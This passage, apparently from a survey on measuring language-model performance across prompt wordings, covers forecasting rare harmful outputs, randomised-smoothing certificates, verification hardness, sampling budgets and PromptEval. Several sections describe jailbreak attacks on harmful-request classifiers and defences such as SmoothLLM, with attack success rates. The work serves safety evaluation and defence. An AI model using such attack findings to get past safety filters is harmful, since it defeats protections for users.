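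The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, presumably because a few forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

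In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how different system prompts would affect multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where the small sample had shown no problem, the ones that need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

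These forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular chatbot may get millions of times more requests than a typical test contains. The forecasts are reasonable for planning ordinary use, but they can't be relied on against a determined attacker.

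### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They asked how often language models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token when given random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times for each type of input.

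One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution $Q$ that favours the rare output, and then corrects for this. If $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of input $x$ under the two distributions, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{D(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rare output on }x_j].$$

Suppose the output occurs once in a million inputs under $D$ and half the time under $Q$, and every input that produces it is 500,000 times more likely under $Q$. Each occurrence then counts as 1/500,000, and the estimate averages 0.5/500,000, or one in a million. Attacks can help in choosing $Q$, because the inputs they find show where it should concentrate. The correction keeps a very rare input from counting as much as a common one.

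The other approach runs the model on ordinary inputs, without searching for the failure, and uses the distribution of the model's internal activations to estimate how often they would reach the region that produces the rare output. The better of its two versions splits the activations for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

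Importance sampling was the more accurate approach in these tests, but it fails if nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. The second approach also did better than ordinary sampling, though a simple version of it was barely better. This approach works only if the parts it combines are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so its estimates can be biased.

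Both methods are still far from practical use on the models that companies release. Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently, which produces incoherent text, and studied a single output token. But a harmful plan takes many tokens and could be worded in many ways.

### Turning an average into a guarantee

In one method, randomised smoothing, an average under random noise gives a guarantee about the worst case. For each input, the evaluator runs a classifier on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. This procedure forms a new, smoothed classifier. A change to the input must alter many of the noisy results to change the smoothed classifier's answer.

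The best-known certificate of this kind, which Chen and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues (2019), uses Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p_A$ of noisy copies get the same class, with $p_A$ above one half, then no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal probability $\Phi$ from the formula for a straight boundary, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

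The earlier formula for a straight boundary explains the result. If an image lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from such a boundary, a share $p_A$ of its noisy copies falls on the same side as the image. Moving the image to the boundary leaves only half the copies on that side, so they are no longer a majority. Among all classifiers with the same $p_A$, the one with a straight boundary is the easiest to fool, so the radius holds for the others too.

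The evaluator can only estimate $p_A$. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original classifier may still fail on a tiny change, so to benefit from the guarantee, the owner has to run many noisy copies of every real input.

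### Certificates that count changed words

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, so researchers hide or replace words at random and count how many words an attacker may change. Suppose a classifier sees only $s$ randomly chosen words of an $n$-word review, with the others masked. If an attacker replaces $d$ words and the mask happens to cover all of them, the classifier sees exactly the same text as before. The attack can matter only when at least one replaced word is visible, which has probability

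$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The share of masked copies that get the original answer can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$. With two classes, the majority answer does not change if $p_A-\Delta$ is above 0.5.

For a 20-word review with four visible words, $\Delta$ is 0.20 for one replaced word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. If 95% of the masked copies are classified as positive, the answer is safe against two replacements but possibly not three. With ten visible words, $\Delta$ is already 0.5 for one replacement, so no certificate is possible. The method therefore needs heavy masking, which means the classifier must be able to classify a review from a few scattered words.

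*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with words of similar meaning to make this easier. It discards filled-in texts whose meaning differs from the largest group's and multiplies $\Delta$ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, which increases the certified number of words. But if an attacker changes a hidden word, a filler based on that word may change too, so the simple argument about identical masked texts no longer applies. The guarantee then depends on whether the stability factor is correct.

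The method also first uses a language model to remove unimportant words, and the certificate covers only the shortened text. An attacker who edits the full text might influence which words remain.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. If a classifier labels "The film was really good" positive with a certified radius of one word, it must also label "The film was not good" positive, which is incorrect.

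Chen and colleagues calculate certificates for language models that decide whether a request is harmful. They compare how probable each possible noisy text is given the original request and given an altered one. They assume that the model makes its mistakes on the texts where mistakes would do the most damage, within the limits set by the measured average. With random token replacement, GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on a set of harmful requests. When the attacker could change only text added after the request, Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens.

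These guarantees are small, but testing with attacks alone would suggest much greater robustness. Against three defences that alter prompts at random, Chen and colleagues' search left refusal rates between 62% and 88%, even though it could add 20 tokens. They suspect the randomness obstructed the search without removing the failures. The true worst case lies between the certified guarantee and the search result.

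One of those defences, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and lets the answers vote. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that success rates fell gradually and didn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted success rate after $k$ changes was

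$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which is about 4% after six changes. They therefore propose a certificate that assumes only that the attack fails with a stated probability, such as 95%.

This assumption is more realistic, but it makes the certificate depend on the attacks in the sample, and an attacker with a new method may do better. The vote can also look safer than it is if one fitted rate is used for all attacks, because an average rate hides differences between them, as it did with pass@k. If the altered copies always stop four out of five attacks and never stop the other one, voting doesn't help.

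## The cost of each measure for large models

Suppose a question has thirty words and each word has six possible choices. The choices combine into $6^{30}$, or about $2\times10^{23}$, sentences. A program that collected a million answers a second would need about 7 billion years to try them all. Most of these sentences would be clumsy or change the meaning, but even if only one in a billion were a valid paraphrase, trying just the valid ones would take about seven years for this one question.

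An evaluator can't compute exact worst-case, average-case or best-case scores over a very large set of wordings by trying every one. Cao and colleagues' benchmark has only eleven wordings of each request, so eleven runs per request give all three scores over that list, apart from sampling noise. For larger sets, an evaluator can estimate the average with relatively few runs, but testing gives only a lower bound on the best score and an upper bound on the worst.

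### Proofs about every input

An evaluator who has a model's weights could try formal verification, which means proving something about all inputs at once. The evaluator has to decide whether any allowed input leads to a wrong answer for the worst case, or to a right answer for the best case. Computing an exact average over equally likely inputs requires counting the allowed inputs that lead to a right answer.

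All of these problems are hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that finding even one input that violates a given requirement is NP-complete for neural networks. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The paper also proves that counting all such inputs is #P-complete, which is at least as hard. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had already shown that counting is #P-hard even for binarised networks, a simplified kind whose weights can only be 1 or −1.

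Marzari and colleagues also give an exact method for counting violations. A verifier checks whether a region of inputs contains any violations and whether it contains any acceptable inputs. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. For a tiny network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, the method counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%. It is too slow for even moderately large networks, so the researchers developed an approximate version that bounds the share of violations with a stated confidence. They tested this version on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which are far smaller than language models.

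The results are even worse for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any text makes a transformer that reads text and outputs a label give a stated output. For an idealised version with no limit on text length, this problem is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly for every model. Limiting the length makes the problem decidable but still at least NP-complete. Storing each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, also makes it decidable, but solving it can still take exponential time or worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, a class of even harder problems.

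These theorems describe the hardest models of each type, so a proof about a particular trained model might be easier. They also apply only to exact answers. Computing the average exactly is at least as hard as computing the worst case exactly, but the average is much easier to estimate.

### 738 answers for one question

The Monte Carlo estimate described earlier, the plain mean over randomly drawn variants, comes with a guarantee called Hoeffding's inequality. If an evaluator draws $m$ variants independently from the variant distribution and each mark lies between 0 and 1, then

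$$P\bigl(|\hat a_i-a_i|\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

An error below 5 points means $\epsilon=0.05$, and 95% confidence means the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so $m\ge\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 draws. An error below 1 point requires 18,445 draws, because making the error five times smaller takes 25 times as many draws.

The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of possible variants, so 738 are enough whether the question has a thousand paraphrases or $10^{23}$. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the largest possible spread in the scores. If a model answers about 95% of the wordings correctly, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 5 points with about 73 draws.

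Most studies use far fewer draws. With ten, the inequality guarantees only that the estimate for a question is within 43 points of the true average.

### One random wording for each question

Evaluators usually want the average over a whole benchmark, and for this they don't need an accurate average for each question. Suppose an evaluator draws a single variant $v_i$ for each of $n$ questions. The expected mean mark is

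$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(v_i)\right]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{v_i\sim D_i}[s_i(v_i)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i.$$

The right-hand side is the benchmark's average-case score, so one random wording per question gives an unbiased estimate of it. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these marks too. With 738 questions, one answer to each is enough to estimate the overall average to within 5 points, but it reveals very little about any individual question. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that a single answer is least informative when the chance of success is near one half.

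More wordings per question can even be a poor use of the budget. Suppose the questions are a random sample from a large pool, and the evaluator tries $m$ wordings of each. Let $\sigma_Q^2$ be the variance of the questions' average-case scores, and let $\sigma_V^2$ be the average variance of the marks within a question, from wording and chance together. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{nm}=\frac{m\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_V^2}{B},$$

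where $B=nm$ is the total number of answers. For a fixed $B$, this is smallest at $m=1$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related problem, dividing a budget of responses between prompts and repeated responses to each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a benchmark score in a similar way and calls more questions the simplest way to reduce it.

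For example, let $\sigma_Q^2=0.12$, $\sigma_V^2=0.04$ and $B=1{,}000$. A thousand questions with one wording each give a standard error of 1.3 points, while a hundred questions with ten wordings each give 3.5 points.

The advice changes if the evaluator has already used every question and cares only about this benchmark. The first term then disappears, and extra wordings are the way to reduce the remaining error. In the formula of *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which covers tests of judge models, the first term shrinks to zero as the sample grows to the whole benchmark. With 1,000 questions and the variances above, the standard error is 0.6 points with one wording per question and 0.3 points with four.

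The evaluator has to draw a new instruction template for each question, because the effect of a single randomly chosen template never averages out. If templates' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one template will typically be off by about 3 points, even with a million questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore this effect, miss the true value more often as the number of questions grows.

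### A pilot to plan the spending

Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that varies the questions, prompts, judges and repeated runs to find which matters most. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, while prompts and their interactions accounted for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

Messing then compared three ways to use the same number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The first plan asked each question three times with the same prompt, and the second asked each question once, also with a single prompt. The third used the pilot's results, adding questions until they ran out and then adding prompts. The first plan's errors were 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the third's. The second plan stopped improving when it ran out of questions, and its error was about twice the third's when the number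 of calls was large.

The same advice would be wrong for AILuminate, a safety benchmark which needs a judge model to grade answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each was projected to halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only about 5% more.

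A plan with one wording per question also cannot show how much a model's scores vary between wordings. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends using at least three rewordings per question to estimate this variance and spending the rest of the budget on more questions.

### What a sample says about the extremes

Let $S$ be the set of variants that an evaluator has tried and $V$ the full set. Then

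$$\min_{v\in V}s(v)\le\min_{v\in S}s(v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{v\in S}s(v)\le\max_{v\in V}s(v).$$

The sampled worst score is an upper bound on the true worst, and the sampled best is a lower bound on the true best. An answer to a single valid paraphrase can prove that a successful or harmful wording exists, but even a thousand wrong answers don't prove that no wording works.

If a model answers a question correctly under only one wording in a million, its best-case score for that question is 1, but 738 random draws have less than a 0.1% chance of finding such a wording. If all 738 draws fail, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of wordings succeed. In a set of $2\times10^{23}$ equally likely sentences, almost $10^{21}$ could still succeed. The methods for forecasting rare failures discussed earlier can extrapolate beyond a sample, but they don't provide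 bounds.

The inequalities also assume that the marks are correct and free of sampling noise.

When answers are marked 0 or 1, the evaluator can stop at the first right answer when measuring the best case, and at the first wrong answer when measuring the worst. If a model is right on 80% of random wordings, finding a right answer takes 1.25 tries on average and finding a wrong one takes five. In the MultiQ&A experiment, a best-case test could have stopped at the first right answer on 79.4% of the questions. A best-case test takes the most tries on questions where every answer so far has been wrong, because nothing indicates when to give up.

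### Searching for a better prompt

A search can raise the lower bound on the best score faster than random draws, because it uses earlier results to choose what to try next. One common method tests many prompts on a few questions, drops the weaker half, uses the saved calls to test the rest on more questions, and repeats. If it starts with 64 prompts and ten questions each, one prompt remains after six rounds of 640 calls. The last two prompts are each tested on 630 questions, whereas dividing the same 3,840 calls equally would test each prompt on only 60.

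*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) reports that its search methods beat dividing the budget equally among prompts at every budget tested. The improvement can be small. On a summarisation task with 30 prompts for Gemma 7B, using a measure that combines several goals, the better method scored 0.1147 at the smallest budget, compared with 0.1105 for equal division, and 0.1195 at the largest, compared with 0.1173.

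A search can also overfit to the test questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the test conditions, especially when the budget was small. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the accuracies of 200 templates all to within 5 points with 95% confidence requires 1,798 questions per template, or about 360,000 answers in total. Accepting a rough search and then testing only the winner on 738 new questions takes far fewer answers.

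A per-question best-case score doesn't require new questions, because it means only that some wording of that question works. The wording found by the search proves this, provided that it doesn't give the answer away.

Messing estimates that tests designed to average over several configurations cut about 43% from the range of scores available to developers who report only the best of many configurations.

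### PromptEval

Even a finite list of templates can require a lot of computation. Applying 100 templates to MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions takes about 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for estimating all 100 template scores from a small fraction of these answers.

The method first chooses which pairs of template and question to run. It repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest answers so far and adds one of the least-used questions that this template hasn't yet been run with. This spreads the answers evenly over templates and questions.

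PromptEval then fits a statistical model from educational testing, where researchers use it to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Here the templates take the place of the students. If $\theta_t$ is the quality of template $t$ and $\beta_i$ the difficulty of question $i$, the probability of a right answer is

$$p_{ti}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_t-\beta_i)}}.$$

A template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. More elaborate versions of PromptEval predict $\theta_t$ from template features such as punctuation or an embedding, so answers from one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

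Next, the method fills in the missing marks with the predicted probabilities. If $T_t$ is the set of questions that template $t$ has had, its estimated score is

$$\hat S_t=\frac1n\left(\sum_{i\in T_t}s_i(t)+\sum_{i\notin T_t}\hat p_{ti}\right).$$

Suppose a model has answered 10 of 100 questions using one template and got 6 right, but these 10 were harder than most. If the predicted probability of a correct answer averages 0.75 over the other 90, the template's estimated score is $(6+67.5)/100$, or 73.5%, instead of the 60% measured on the first 10.

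Finally, PromptEval sorts the estimated scores and computes their quantiles. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve.

The method is meant for evaluators who can run only a small share of the grid, for example under 5%. Its tests used between 200 and 1,600 answers per task, or roughly 1% to 9% of the grid, on data from MMLU, BIG-bench Hard (a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench) and LMentry (simple language tasks). With 100 templates, 200 answers are only two per template, so the plain average for a template can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with 1,600 answers, a plain average can have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, which makes the templates look far more different than they are.

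PromptEval was generally much more accurate than these plain averages. It estimated the median well from 200 answers but usually needed more for the highest and lowest quantiles. Its advantage shrank when the researchers kept only a fifth of the templates, and its errors were larger on the MMLU subjects with the most questions. Fitting the basic versions takes seconds on a laptop. A version with specially trained embeddings was somewhat more accurate in some tests, but training it took 70 hours on graphics processors, plus about 350 hours to find good settings.

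The model assumes that template quality and question difficulty add up, so a template that is better on one question should be better on all of them. Sadrieh's tests contradict this, because the best template varied across examples. In the earlier four-question table, templates A and B have the same total score, so the basic model would give them equal predicted scores on every question, but A is right on question 2 and B on question 3. These prediction errors may largely cancel in a template's total score, but they make PromptEval unsuitable for estimating per-question best and worst scores.

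Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true quantiles as the numbers of templates and questions grow, if the statistical model is correct. The proof gives no margin of error for 100 templates and 200 answers. The quantiles describe only the templates in the list, so the 95% quantile may be well below the score of the best prompt anyone could write.

The same method works for a judge model's prompt. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the prompt and estimated the resulting scores of four language models from about 2% of the 80,500 possible judgements. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the versions.

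### Tokens and money

In MultiQ&A, Cho and Watson used 717.5 million tokens to run a large test over several wordings of each question. Rewriting the questions took 115.8 million tokens and answering them took 601.7 million. That is about 267 tokens per answer, or 1,907 per original question once rewriting is included. Answering only the original questions would have taken about 100 million tokens, so the five rewordings made the test use about seven times as many.

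Most of these tokens were unnecessary for estimating the average. An evaluator could estimate the overall average to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, by picking 18,445 of the questions at random and asking each in one of its six wordings, also picked at random. At the same rates, this would take about 11 million tokens, or 1.5% of the total. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the full experiment would cost about $7,200 and the smaller one about $110.

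Long agent tasks are far more expensive. For example, ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness cost about $26,000. The table shows what different plans would cost for a set of agent tasks at this price per run.

| Plan for each task | Runs of the full set | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 1 | $26,000 |
| Eleven wordings, one run each | 11 | $286,000 |
| Eleven wordings, 20 runs each | 220 | $5.7 million |
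| 738 random wordings | 738 | $19.2 million |

Testing each task with one randomly chosen wording takes no more model runs than an ordinary test, though the variants still have to be written, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the average score across wordings. But agent benchmarks often contain few tasks. With 100 tasks and one answer each, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within 14 points of the true average with 95% confidence.

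Finding the best and worst scores over eleven wordings would strain many research budgets, and running each wording 20 times would exceed most of them. An evaluator could instead test a few tasks thoroughly and spend the remaining money on running each of the other tasks once.

### Closed models

Many of the most capable models are closed, so an evaluator can send prompts and read answers but can't inspect the weights. The evaluator can still estimate an average, which requires only the marks given to the answers. Methods that need the weights, such as formal verification and Zhou and colleagues' correction for layout changes, can't be used.

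Searching for the best or worst prompt is also harder without the model's weights. The evaluator can't calculate which change to a prompt would have the most effect and has to find out by trial, so an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence that no better or worse prompt exists. If the provider also hides the model's token probabilities, the evaluator can estimate a small failure rate only by counting failures. Certificates from randomised smoothing are still possible in principle.

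Providers' content filters can block responses and leave data missing. Cho and Watson recorded 2,293 cases in which OpenAI's filters prevented a response, 638 of them on MMLU. This is about 0.1% of the number of answers they collected, so it could hardly affect their averages. In a safety test, where many prompts mention violence or weapons, the missing answers could be a large share of the total, and leaving them out would bias the score.

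The evaluator also has no control over the computers that run a closed model. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which technical differences in how a model was run were enough to give accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature zero. A provider may also update the model during a long test. An evaluator can guard against both problems by mixing the wordings in random order and repeating a few identical prompts throughout the test, so that a change in the system isn't mistaken for an effect of wording.
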